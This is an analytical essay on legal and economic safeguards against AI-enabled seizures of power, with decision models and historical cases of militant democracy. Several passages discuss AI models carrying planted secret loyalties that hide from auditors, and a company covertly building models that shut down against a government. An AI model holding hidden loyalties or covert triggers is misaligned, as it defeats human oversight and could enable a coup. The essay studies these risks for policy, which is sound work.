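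They accept many anticipatory measures, so the disagreement is mostly about which ones to take. They think voluntary evaluations before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They want laboratories that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and they want hospitals, schools and power grids to get help finding their security flaws. The AI Futures Project lists whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting among the policies both groups support.

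Their position doesn't fully address power grabs. The 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, which is central to the fear of an automated coup. Its evidence of slow adoption comes largely from cautious institutions such as hospitals. The AI Futures Project argues instead that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that AI companies, politicians' staff and armed forces matter most. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth $800 million to four AI companies.

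Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when computer worms first spread, teenagers could bring down leading websites before the industry developed better defences. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk, because many still have weak defences. The internet could recover from early failures because the people who repaired it kept their jobs and authority. An attack on courts or legislatures could remove the people who would repair them, so these institutions would need their defences before the first successful attack.

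In their November 2026 position, Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on institutional reform. They chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while defenders of the status quo take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, consider institutions an important source of stability that needs serious reform, and want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks.

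They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would remove many of the employees who might expose a secret loyalty. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced in open-ended research. But the researchers see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and expect AI to keep improving quickly, so companies may not need those employees indefinitely.

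Some bottlenecks deserve protection, such as a slow official who may delay an unlawful order. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably ask whether AI could speed up clinical trials, where slowness delays medicines.

### What a president can already do

In a lecture published by the Institute for Law and AI, Rozenshtein argues that much of the danger requires no new kind of AI. He describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. They rely on powers presidents already hold and on technology that exists or is only a few years away.

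More than 40 national emergencies were in force in late 2025, and courts usually defer when a president invokes one. Past emergencies eventually faded, but constant AI-enabled attacks could provide a permanent justification for emergency power. AI could also expand law enforcement. Police and prosecutors choose which offences to pursue because they cannot pursue them all. With AI, a president could find every person who had overstayed a visa and claim to be faithfully executing the law. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore minor cases.

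Rozenshtein's third mechanism is persuasion, because the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech and AI makes personalised messages almost free. The fourth is secrecy, because AI systems that nobody can fully explain could carry out classified operations in minutes, before Congress knew about them. The last is control of the executive branch. Presidents have never been able to supervise millions of employees, but a model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against the president's likely wishes. In 2025 DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future. Meta could not have refused this use because the model was freely available, so open models can help an incumbent too.

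Where power accumulates gradually, as it did in Venezuela, this is a strong answer to the objection that these harms are conjecture. It is weaker evidence about a sudden seizure. Rozenshtein is predicting how judges would apply old doctrines to new facts, and a president who enforces every visa rule may be acting harshly but lawfully. He also doubts some of his own remedies, since a president can veto limits on presidential power. That is a reason to pass those limits before any president has such a system to defend. If agencies take years to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account suggests, legislators have those years to act.

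### Constitutions as rules made in advance

The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 provided for impeachment before the office of president existed. They also barred Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, so that no ruler could count on permanent funding for soldiers. They set no such limit for the navy, which they feared less. They adopted these safeguards without calculating the probability of a military dictatorship. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison called dependence on the people the main control on government but added that "experience has taught mankind the necessity of auxiliary precautions."

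Much of that experience came from other countries. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 had banned standing armies in peacetime without Parliament's consent, after King James II kept one. The American rule was anticipatory for the new republic but was based on an abuse elsewhere. Supporters of AI safeguards can say the same about a ban on personally loyal robot armies, because rulers with personally loyal human armies have overthrown many governments. They have much less experience with designing audits of AI training.

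Critics of speculative rules could also cite the delegates' mistakes. The delegates gave each presidential elector two votes and made the runner-up vice president, without allowing for organised parties. In the election of 1800 Thomas Jefferson tied with Aaron Burr, his own party's candidate for vice president, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. A constitutional amendment fixed the problem in 1804. The army clause has held up better, perhaps because it limits funding and mentions no particular weapon.

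### Which safeguards survive the objections

Of these objections, only the demand for well-founded probabilities before acting would rule out every early safeguard, and it would also rule out the two-year limit on army funding. But it is a reasonable objection to measures so expensive that only a high probability of a power grab could justify them.

Sunstein's objection defeats general bans on automated decisions, rules that require proof of safety, and agencies with authority over every model, but it has little force against laws that divide command of military AI or protect officials who report unlawful orders. The risk of regulating the wrong thing counts mainly against rules that name a particular device, since a plotter can choose another. A rule about who may give orders is harder to avoid. Present abuses and lost services are reasons to prefer some safeguards to others. For example,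 a record of who ordered an account freeze would help someone whose bank account an agency has wrongly frozen today.

Compulsory audits for secret loyalties are the hardest case to judge. They burden honest companies and address the least proven part of the danger, and auditors may not know what to look for. But a secret loyalty may show no sign until someone uses it, so waiting for better evidence could mean acting too late.

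## Weighing the costs of acting too early and too late

A legislature has to decide whether to require audits for secret loyalties without knowing how likely a seizure of power is. A small decision model can show how likely a seizure would have to be before a safeguard was worth adopting. It uses six quantities, all covering the same period, such as ten years:

- *p* is the chance that someone successfully seizes power if the government does not adopt the safeguard.
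- *r* is the share of that chance that the safeguard removes.
- *L* is the loss from a successful seizure.
- *C* is the cost of the safeguard, including the useful work it delays.
- *q* is the chance that someone abuses the safeguard itself, for example by using audits to punish companies that support the opposition.
- *A* is the loss if that happens.

On average the safeguard prevents a loss of *prL* and costs *C* + *qA*, so acting pays when *prL* is greater than *C* + *qA*. Dividing by *rL* gives the threshold, the lowest value of *p* at which the safeguard is worth having:

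*p*∗ = (*C* + *qA*) / (*rL*)

As an invented example, suppose a seizure would cost 1,000 units, and a safeguard costing 1 unit would remove a fifth of the risk. Abuse of the safeguard would cost 300. If the chance of abuse is 1%, the safeguard's expected cost is 1 + 3 = 4. Its expected benefit is 200 times the chance of a seizure, so it is worth adopting if that chance is above 4/200, or 2%. If the chance of abuse is 5%, the expected cost is 16 and the threshold rises to 8%. Without the risk of abuse, the threshold would be only 0.5%, which shows how much that risk can matter.

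### Two kinds of mistake

A government can adopt a safeguard that it turns out not to need, or fail to adopt one that it does. With a 1% chance of abuse, the expected losses are:

| | Nobody would have seized power | Someone would have seized power |
|---|---|---|
| Government adopts the safeguard | 4 | 804 |
| Government does nothing | 0 | 1,000 |

An unnecessary safeguard wastes 4 units. Going without a necessary one loses an extra 196, 49 times as much. The government should therefore be willing to adopt the safeguard even if it expects it to prove unnecessary 49 times out of 50. This is hard on the politicians responsible, because critics will usually be able to say afterwards that the threat never appeared, and even when it does appear, this safeguard fails four times in five.

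The imbalance disappears if abuse would be as bad as the seizure itself, as it might be if a president took power using an agency that controls every advanced AI model. *A* then equals *L*, and if the direct cost is small, acting is worthwhile only when *pr* is greater than *q*, meaning that the safeguard lowers the total risk of losing self-government. Suppose the risk is 4% and the agency removes a fifth of it, leaving 3.2%. If there is a 1% chance that a president uses the agency to seize power, the total rises to 4.2%, and the country is worse off than before it acted.

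### Waiting for a warning

Legislators can also wait for a warning before acting. Suppose that half the risk comes from seizures that would follow a warning, that institutions would act on the warning in time, and that a late safeguard would work as well as an early one. Acting now would add protection only against the other half of the risk, so its extra benefit is half as large and the threshold rises from 2% to 4%. If only a quarter of the risk comes from such seizures, the threshold is about 2.7%.

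The 4% threshold is an upper bound, because the calculation counts the safeguard's 4-unit cost only for a government that acts now. A government that adopts the safeguard after a warning also bears that cost. If there is a 30% chance of a warning that leads to adoption, counting false alarms, waiting has an expected cost of 1.2 units. Acting now then costs only 2.8 units more than waiting, and the threshold falls to 2.8%. Legislators might also learn from a warning how to target the law better, but a government that has already acted can use the same evidence to amend it.

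Legislators who wait don't have to wait indefinitely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on the economics of pacing AI, draws on a distinction between risk that accrues with time and risk that accrues with technological progress. Much of the risk of a power grab is of the second kind. For example, a coup that relies on an automated army can't happen until such an army exists. If the safeguard's cost of 4 units is spread evenly over ten years, postponing it for a year makes sense as long as the risk in that year is below 0.2%. But legislators have to start before the risk reaches that level, because laws take time to pass. After the attack on the Capitol, Congress took almost two years to clarify how it counts electoral votes.

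### Quasi-option value

Waiting is especially valuable when it brings information and acting now would rule out a later choice. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Even planners who are indifferent to risk will make irreversible decisions too often if they replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and ignore what they might learn.

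The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to let AI agents control all its payments. Suppose it could not rebuild its human staff afterwards. In the first of two periods, the agents would save 10 units. In the second, there is an 80% chance that they prove trustworthy and save 60, and a 20% chance that a president can use them to cut off the courts and the legislature, for a net loss of 100.

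| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Automate now | 10 + 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 | 38 |
| Never automate | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, test the agents, and automate only if they are trustworthy | 0.8 × 60 | 48 |

A government that compares only "now" with "never" will automate at once. Waiting is better by 10, even though it gives up the first period's savings, because the tests let the government avoid the disaster.

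Economists use "quasi-option value" for two slightly different numbers. A government that waited but learned nothing would still automate in the second period, for an expected value of 28, so the information is worth 20. This is what Arrow and Fisher meant by the term. Subtracting the 10 units of lost savings leaves a net gain of 10, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for this net gain. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) sets out the exact relation between the value of learning and the net value of keeping a choice open.

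Either way, delay is useful only if the government learns something from it, so "wait until we know more" is a weak argument without a plan to find out. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the investor learns by waiting. If the tests could not distinguish trustworthy agents from disloyal ones, waiting would be worth 28, compared with 38 for automating at once.

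### When people learn only by using AI

Some dangers may show up only once a technology is in use. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which wider adoption makes a regulator more likely to discover a harm. Suppose that in each period the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the regulator can learn from use and then reverse course, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start is best only up to about 15%, and partial adoption is best for a range above that.

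Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They find that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses and misinformation. His model treats a period without incident as evidence of safety, which is reasonable for those harms but not for a secret loyalty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a ministry's AI system is disloyal. If a year of use had an 80% chance of exposing a disloyal system, a year without incident would reduce the probability of disloyalty to about 2%. If the system hid its loyalty well enough that the chance of exposure was only 5%, the probability would fall only to 9.5%. In that case, the ministry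 would have learned almost nothing about the system's loyalty while becoming more dependent on it.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Automation is the irreversible step in the payments example, but failing to act can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied this case using polluted lakes. If a government controls pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can allow pollution again. If it waits until another species has replaced the trout, cleaning the water may not bring the trout back. Similarly, a legislature can repeal a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but it cannot pass a missing one after a president has shut the legislature down.

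Repeal is often harder than that comparison suggests. An agency acquires staff who want to keep their jobs, and companies that have paid to comply may not want competitors to avoid the same expense. Bad drafting can also last a long time. Congress wrote its 1887 law on counting electoral votes to prevent another disputed presidential election, but did not fix the law's ambiguities for 135 years.

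Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, showed that unrecoverable spending gives a government a reason to wait, while irreparable damage gives it a reason to act sooner. In his basic model, the harm from pollution changes unpredictably and the cost of controlling it is entirely unrecoverable. If the discount rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify acting. At a volatility of 10%, it should wait until the harm is about 1.4 times that level. The government in this model can always act later, but one that waits too long to prevent a power grab may lose its ability to act.

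An example shows how much it matters whether a law can be repealed. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the danger is real. If it is, a seizure would succeed in one of two periods, each equally likely. The safeguard again removes a fifth of the risk, and it costs 2 units in each period. If the government survives the first period, it learns from research whether the danger is real.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
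|---|---|
| Pass a law now that nobody can repeal | 2 |
| Wait one period, then act only if the danger is real | about 3 |
| Pass a law now and repeal it if the danger is not real | about 4 |

Acting now is the best choice if the government can reverse the decision later, and the worst if it can't. But real research would rarely give such a clear answer, and a law that the government can easily repeal may also be easy for a plotter to repeal.

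Economists have argued for decades about whether irreversible climate change or unrecoverable investment matters more for climate policy. In *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, Ha-Duong (1998) found that earlier studies had reached every possible answer. Nordhaus found that allowing for uncertainty raised the best level of emission control by about half. Kolstad found that unrecoverable investment mattered more than irreversible climate change, except where the effects were catastrophic, and Peck and Teisberg found that the timing of new information made little difference to short-run emissions. In Ha-Duong's own calculations, irreversible environmental damage usually mattered more. More recently, the economist Charles Sims has written that the costs and political inflexibility of policy often have the larger effect.

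The disagreement is partly about how fast people learn about a risk and how fast it grows. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and the risk that the climate could tip suddenly favour early action. By the same reasoning, the case for acting early is strongest for secret loyalties, because they are designed to stay hidden and researchers may learn about them slowly while AI companies automate their own work quickly. The case is weaker for openly loyal robot soldiers, which would give legislators more notice.

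### Guesses as inputs

Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on such dangers makes speculation look like measurement. They point out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. They are writing about human extinction, but their objection also applies to *p*, which is largely a guess.

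Judging whether a risk exceeds a threshold requires less precision than forecasting it. Someone who thinks the chance of a seizure is anywhere between 3% and 30% can support a safeguard with a 2% threshold without narrowing the range. If their range runs from 0.1% to 10%, the calculation can't determine whether the safeguard is justified, and it would be dishonest to pick the middle of the range and present the result as an answer.

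Guesses about how well the safeguard works matter just as much. If it removes a tenth of the risk instead of a fifth, the threshold doubles to 4%. But researchers can test a safeguard more easily than they can predict the future. For example, they could train hidden loyalties into test models and count how many the auditors find. This could show that an audit was useless before a legislature made it compulsory, though it would not show how well auditors would do against a real plotter, who would try harder to hide.

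### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Another objection is that a large enough *L* can justify anything. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will do so. His expected gain is therefore nearly 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

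Anyone who counts a seizure as the loss of trillions of years of freedom, as Forethought's lock-in argument would allow, risks making the same mistake. Similarly, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a society could be willing to give up a substantial share of its consumption to avoid a risk of extinction that seems almost negligible.

Philosophers have not found a way to weigh tiny probabilities against enormous values without serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to multiply the time by ten in exchange for a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting it, and repeats the offer 50,000 times. Each trade looks sensible, but a person who takes them all has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra time. A theory that recommends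 every trade is reckless, while one that recommends stopping at some point is timid, because it sacrifices an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They note that the same problem arises for losses. A reckless theory would accept a certain ten-year dictatorship to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently long one. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can stop using formal decision theory when it gives bad results, since humans have managed without it for most of their history.

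The problem is less severe for power grabs than for magic muggers, because a 2% chance is not tiny and an *L* of 1,000 times the safeguard's cost is not vast. Supporters of a safeguard can check whether their case relies on astronomical numbers by setting *L* to the harm from a regime that lasts sixteen years, as Pinochet's did. If the safeguard is still worthwhile at that value, the case for it doesn't depend on harm lasting trillions of years.

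A vast *L* should also raise the cost of abuse, *A*, because a dictatorship that begins with the abuse of a safeguard could last as long as any other. In the original example, *A* is 30% of *L*. If both become a thousand times larger, the threshold falls only from 2% to 1.5%, or from 8% to 7.5% with a 5% chance of abuse. Larger stakes eventually make the direct cost irrelevant, but they don't justify a safeguard that is itself likely to be abused.

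### Losses that resist a price

Many people would refuse to put a price on self-government, and European law gives them some support. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty to regulate AI under international law, cites a European Commission statement that the right degree of precaution "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". The EU's General Court has also held that authorities should put public health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests.

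The objection is sound against any claim that the harm of a coup is exactly 1,000 units, but people can still compare one threat to self-government with another, because both are in the same terms. A safeguard that creates more risk of dictatorship than it removes fails even if nobody puts a number on that harm. Abuse of the safeguard therefore matters more if self-government comes strictly before money, because the safeguard's direct cost no longer counts but its dangers still do.

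Strict priority is hard to maintain, however, because it would require a country to delay every pension by a month if that reduced the risk of a coup by one in a billion. People have to decide how much inconvenience a small gain in safety is worth, and it is better to leave that decision to a legislature than to a formula.

### Ranking safeguards

Even people who disagree about *p* and *L* can often agree on which safeguards to adopt first. The order depends on each safeguard's cost, its risk of abuse and how much protection it gives. Dividing every threshold by the same *L* leaves their order unchanged, and *p* isn't used to calculate them. The following values are again invented, with *L* set to 1,000.

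| Safeguard | *C* | *r* | *q* | *A* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent officials must approve domestic use of military AI | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1% | 300 | 0.8% |
| Compulsory audits for secret loyalties | 2 | 20% | 0.5% | 300 | 1.75% |
| One agency controls every advanced model | 10 | 40% | 5% | 1,000 | 15% |

Someone who thinks *p* is between 2% and 10% would support the approval rule and the audits and reject the agency. If *L* and *A* were ten times larger, the thresholds would be about 0.4% for the approval rule, 0.9% for the audits and 13% for the agency. The gap between the approval rule and the audits is too small to be reliable, because their order would reverse if the approval rule removed only 4% of the risk. The agency's ranking is much more reliable, because its threshold would be higher than that of the audits even if nobody ever abused the agency.

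The order shows where to start, but a high enough *p* can still justify the more dangerous measures. If each of the three measures is considered alone, the agency has the largest net benefit when *p* is above about 28%. Someone who thinks a seizure is that likely could reasonably support powers that others find alarming. But the 28% threshold assumes that *q* stays at 5%. If a seizure is likely because the incumbent wants one, the incumbent is also likely to abuse the agency. At a 15% chance of abuse, the threshold rises to 40%.

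## When powers to protect democracy serve the incumbent

The risk that someone abuses a safeguard has so far been an invented number, but history gives some idea of what raises and lowers it. For about a century, democracies have given their governments special powers against people who want to abolish democracy. The doctrine behind these powers, which lawyers call militant democracy, holds that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would end it.

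### Loewenstein's argument

The term "militant democracy" comes from Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who moved to the United States after the Nazis took power. Loewenstein (1937) argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* that fascism was a technique for winning power, with no real ideas behind it. Fascists used free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament to make democracy unworkable, while their private armies frightened everyone else. They stayed within the law until they were strong enough to ignore it. He blamed the fall of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, partly on its refusal to treat them differently from other citizens.

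Loewenstein expected the objection that laws cannot suppress a political movement. Germany had banned socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the socialists came back. He answered that fascism, unlike socialism, was only a method and not an idea, so a government could defeat it by outlawing its tools. He compared Europe's position to wartime, when democracies had temporarily suspended constitutional rights and survived.

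*Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), the second half of Loewenstein's article, surveyed the laws that European democracies had passed. Many banned political uniforms and party militias, and others let the government dissolve whole parties. Loewenstein noted that legislators usually avoided defining a subversive party and left the decision to the government's discretion. Only some countries allowed an appeal to a court. Czechoslovakia's law of 1933 covered any group that the government thought endangered the republic, and membership was enough to prove guilt.

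The standard objection is that whoever defines the enemies of democracy can include the opposition among them. *Democracy constrained or militant* (Croce, 2024) compares Loewenstein with Carl Schmitt, a jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Croce sees important differences between the two but agrees with critics that Loewenstein's model can exclude people, and finds that it ends up criminalising internal enemies.

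Some of Loewenstein's own examples support the objection. He praised Estonia, where Konstantin Päts, the head of government, declared an emergency in March 1934 and outlawed a far-right veterans' movement that he said was planning a coup. Loewenstein called this "the preservation of democracy by undemocratic methods" and expected one-party rule to be temporary. But Päts was a candidate in a presidential election due the next month, and the veterans' candidate was a favourite to win. Päts called off the vote and was still in office when the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

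In Austria, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss outlawed Communists and Nazis in 1933, then crushed the Socialists, who supported the constitution, in February 1934. Loewenstein condemned this. Finland, by contrast, passed laws against Communists under pressure from the far-right Lapua movement, used the same laws against Lapua when it rebelled in 1932, and continued to hold free elections. A government can therefore turn such powers on new targets without destroying democracy, but in Finland this depended on a president who went no further.

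### How a protective power changes sides

Abuse of such a power tends to develop in four steps. First, a legislature facing a real threat grants a broad power, usually in good faith, because nobody knows what form the threat will take next. Second, someone else wins the office that holds the power, or its holder's aims change. Third, the holder stretches the definition of the threat to cover critics who have broken no law. Fourth, the holder gains control of the court or legislature that is supposed to review these decisions, or finds it too weak to object.

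Weimar Germany went through all four, but its 1922 protective law, under which judges later declined to deport Hitler, was also too weak. According to Loewenstein, Bavaria openly defied the law, hostile or over-legalistic judges weakened it, and the version that parliament renewed in 1930 was feeble. People can therefore cite Weimar both for stronger safeguards, because of this law, and against them, because of Article 48 of its constitution.

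Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president suspend seven basic rights and use the army to restore public order. Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, used it more than a hundred times, often against armed uprisings. On the night of Hitler's putsch in November 1923, he used it to put a general in charge of the executive, and the general gave the power back early the next year. Parliament could cancel any measure a president took under the article, but it never passed the law that was supposed to define its limits.

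Paul von Hindenburg, a monarchist field marshal, became president in 1925. In July 1930 his chancellor failed to get a budget through parliament and imposed it by decree under Article 48. Parliament voted to cancel the decree, so Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version. The constitution gave parliament the power to review decrees, but it also let the president dissolve parliament. In 1932 parliament passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

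By then the government had treated a budget shortfall as a threat to public order, and in July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen treated an elected government as one too. He used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, which controlled Germany's largest police force and was among the republic's main defenders. On 28 February 1933, the day after someone set fire to the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. Police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. None of these measures required a constitutional amendment.

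### Turkey after the coup attempt

Turkey shows what can happen when the holder of the power stays the same. On 15 July 2016, a faction of the armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Aircraft bombed the parliament, and about 250 people died resisting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a US-based preacher and former ally of Erdoğan. Few people doubted that Turkey faced an emergency, and parliament approved emergency rule within a week.

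The government could now make law by decree, and it used decrees to dismiss public employees who had "membership, affiliation, link or connection" with terrorist organisations or with any group that the National Security Council considered a threat. Almost anyone could have a "link or connection", and officials treated an account at a particular bank as evidence of one. The government also dismissed academics who had signed a petition against military operations in Kurdish areas. In November, police arrested Selahattin Demirtaş, the leader of a Kurdish-led opposition party that had condemned the coup.

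The United Nations human rights office counted nearly 160,000 arrests and 152,000 dismissals of public employees in the first eighteen months of Turkey's state of emergency. Around 4,000 of those dismissed were judges and prosecutors. Police had detained two members of the Constitutional Court immediately after the coup attempt. In October 2016 the court abandoned its earlier case law and ruled that it had no authority to review emergency decrees. The government later set up a commission to hear appeals. By January 2023 the commission had decided some 127,000 cases and ruled for the applicant in about 18,000.

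In April 2017, during the state of emergency, 51% of Turkish voters approved constitutional changes that abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president far more power. Emergency rule ended in July 2018, but parliament wrote several emergency powers into ordinary law.

A purge on this scale weakened the state because schools lost teachers, courts lost experienced judges, and the air force lost pilots. A government with capable AI could use it to immediately replace many of the people it dismissed, so it would have less reason to stop.

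### Hungary's sovereignty office

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used a milder instrument against a real threat that it exaggerated. After the 2022 election, Hungarians learned that a group in the United States had raised several million dollars that benefited the opposition's campaign. In December 2023, parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence on public life. The office could demand information and publish its conclusions, but it could not fine or arrest anyone. Under the law, people the office named had no way to challenge its conclusions in court.

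In June 2024 the office began investigating Transparency International's Hungarian branch, which campaigns against corruption, and Átlátszó, an investigative news site. Neither was running for office, so the definition had moved from foreign money in election campaigns to foreign money for organisations that embarrassed the government. The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the law that autumn. In May 2025 a member of the ruling party proposed letting the government list organisations that the office considered a danger to sovereignty and cut off their foreign funds, but the party postponed the vote after large protests.

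Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, which had promised to abolish the office and won the two-thirds majority it needed to do so. Hungarians could still vote out the government that created the office, and a power that leaves elections intact does less lasting damage than one that replaces them. However, the same majority also lets Tisza rewrite the constitution alone, as Orbán's party did in 2011, so the new government could still be dangerous even if it abolishes the office.

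### Romania's annulled election

Romania's cancelled election is harder to judge. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. President Klaus Iohannis then released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok, with signs of help from a foreign state. On 6 December, two days before the second round and after Romanians abroad had started voting, the Constitutional Court cancelled the whole election. The judges cited undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI in the campaign.

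Defenders of the ruling argue that an election is free only if voters can see who is trying to persuade them and who is paying. A president elected with hidden support would have commanded the army and helped direct the intelligence services, so a later court might have been unable to undo the result. Prosecutors produced more evidence after the ruling, and in September 2025 they charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order and described a Russian influence campaign.

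Critics reply that the judges cancelled the election four days after approving the first-round result, relying on intelligence summaries that nobody had tested in open court. The governing parties, whose candidates had both missed the second round, had chosen most of the judges. Elena Lasconi, Georgescu's opponent in the cancelled vote, also condemned the decision. Romanian journalists then reported that one of the governing parties had funded a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises European governments, warned in January 2025 against cancelling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

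The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, but they let another far-right candidate, George Simion, run. Nicușor Dan, an independent from outside the governing parties, won. Iohannis had stayed on past the end of his term and then resigned under pressure. The strongest evidence against calling the annulment a power grab is that the incumbents did not keep the presidency. But the annulment still set a precedent that a less scrupulous court could follow, and AI will make online election manipulation more common, since one person may soon be able to run thousands of convincing fake accounts.

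Romania's court was dealing with video clips rather than the uniformed men Loewenstein's laws targeted. *The State of (Militant) Democracy* (Kuo, 2026) describes how lawyers now apply the doctrine to disinformation in Taiwan, social media companies in the United States, the attempt to keep Donald Trump off the ballot, and the Brazilian courts' moves against fake news. Kuo argues that ordinary law would be enough in some of these cases, and that calling a measure militant democracy mainly encourages judges to examine it less closely and accept a weaker justification for government intervention. Scholars and judges who sincerely want to protect democracy can therefore be the ones who start stretching definitions.

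### A power that Germany has rarely used

The constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949 allows the state to ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order. In more than 75 years Germany has banned two national parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

The procedure makes it difficult to ban a party. The federal government or either chamber of parliament can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can grant it, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree. The Communist case took nearly five years. In 2003 the court dropped a case against the far-right National Democratic Party because the state had informants among its leaders, which made it unclear whether the party or the state was responsible for the conduct at issue. In 2017 the judges found that the same party wanted to abolish democracy but declined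 to ban it because it had no realistic chance of succeeding.

German authorities were not always so restrained outside that court. After the Communist ban, prosecutors investigated well over 100,000 people, many for minor contact with the party. From 1972 the authorities checked the political loyalty of as many as 3.5 million people who held or wanted public jobs. They turned away about 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 260 employees, including schoolteachers. These measures did harm, but far less than Turkey's 152,000 dismissals, and people could still challenge them in court.

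Separating the accuser from the judge seems to explain much of the difference. A chancellor who wants to ban a rival has to persuade judges whom the chancellor cannot dismiss. That protection depends on the court staying independent. After watching governments in Poland and Hungary take over their constitutional courts, German legislators wrote the number of judges and their single twelve-year terms into the constitution in December 2024. The amendment is an anticipatory safeguard that binds future governments.

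Under the 2017 ruling, the court will ban only a party strong enough to be dangerous, and such a party has millions of voters. Some politicians have called for a case against the Alternative for Germany, which came second in the 2025 federal election. In such a case, its rivals would be asking the court to remove their main competitor. Nitzschner, in *Democratising militant democracy?*, welcomes efforts to give such measures a firm democratic basis but doubts that those efforts will succeed.

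### Moving the danger from companies to governments

Like these laws, safeguards against AI-enabled power grabs could end up serving the incumbent, because many of them give the state more power over AI companies. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi that she worries about "shifting probability mass around", meaning that a measure may make one group's power grab less likely but another's more likely.

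Government oversight of AI companies is her clearest example. If inspectors could enter a company, test its unreleased models and order changes, an executive would find it much harder to hide a secret loyalty planted in a model. But officials would also know exactly what the best models could do, have access to them, and be able to threaten the company if it refused a request. A president planning a self-coup would already have these advantages. By nonplus's estimate, most of the risk of extreme concentration of power already comes from routes that involve heads of government, so moving risk towards them could easily do more harm than good.

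Audits for secret loyalties carry the same risk, though less obviously. Hadshar imagines a well-meaning company that secretly builds its models to shut down if a government uses them to seize power. An auditor who found this feature would remove it, removing a check on the government. 80,000 Hours lists such audits among measures that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, so even a relatively safe measure can have this effect.

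This is a weak reason to give up audits. A hidden shutdown gives a company's leaders a veto over an army, to use when they alone decide that a government has gone too far. Until they use it, it looks the same as preparation for a coup. A company could get much of the benefit by publishing the rule, perhaps in a contract stating that its models will refuse to act against the legislature or the courts, whoever gives the order. But a government can punish a company for asking for contractual limits, as the US government did with Anthropic.

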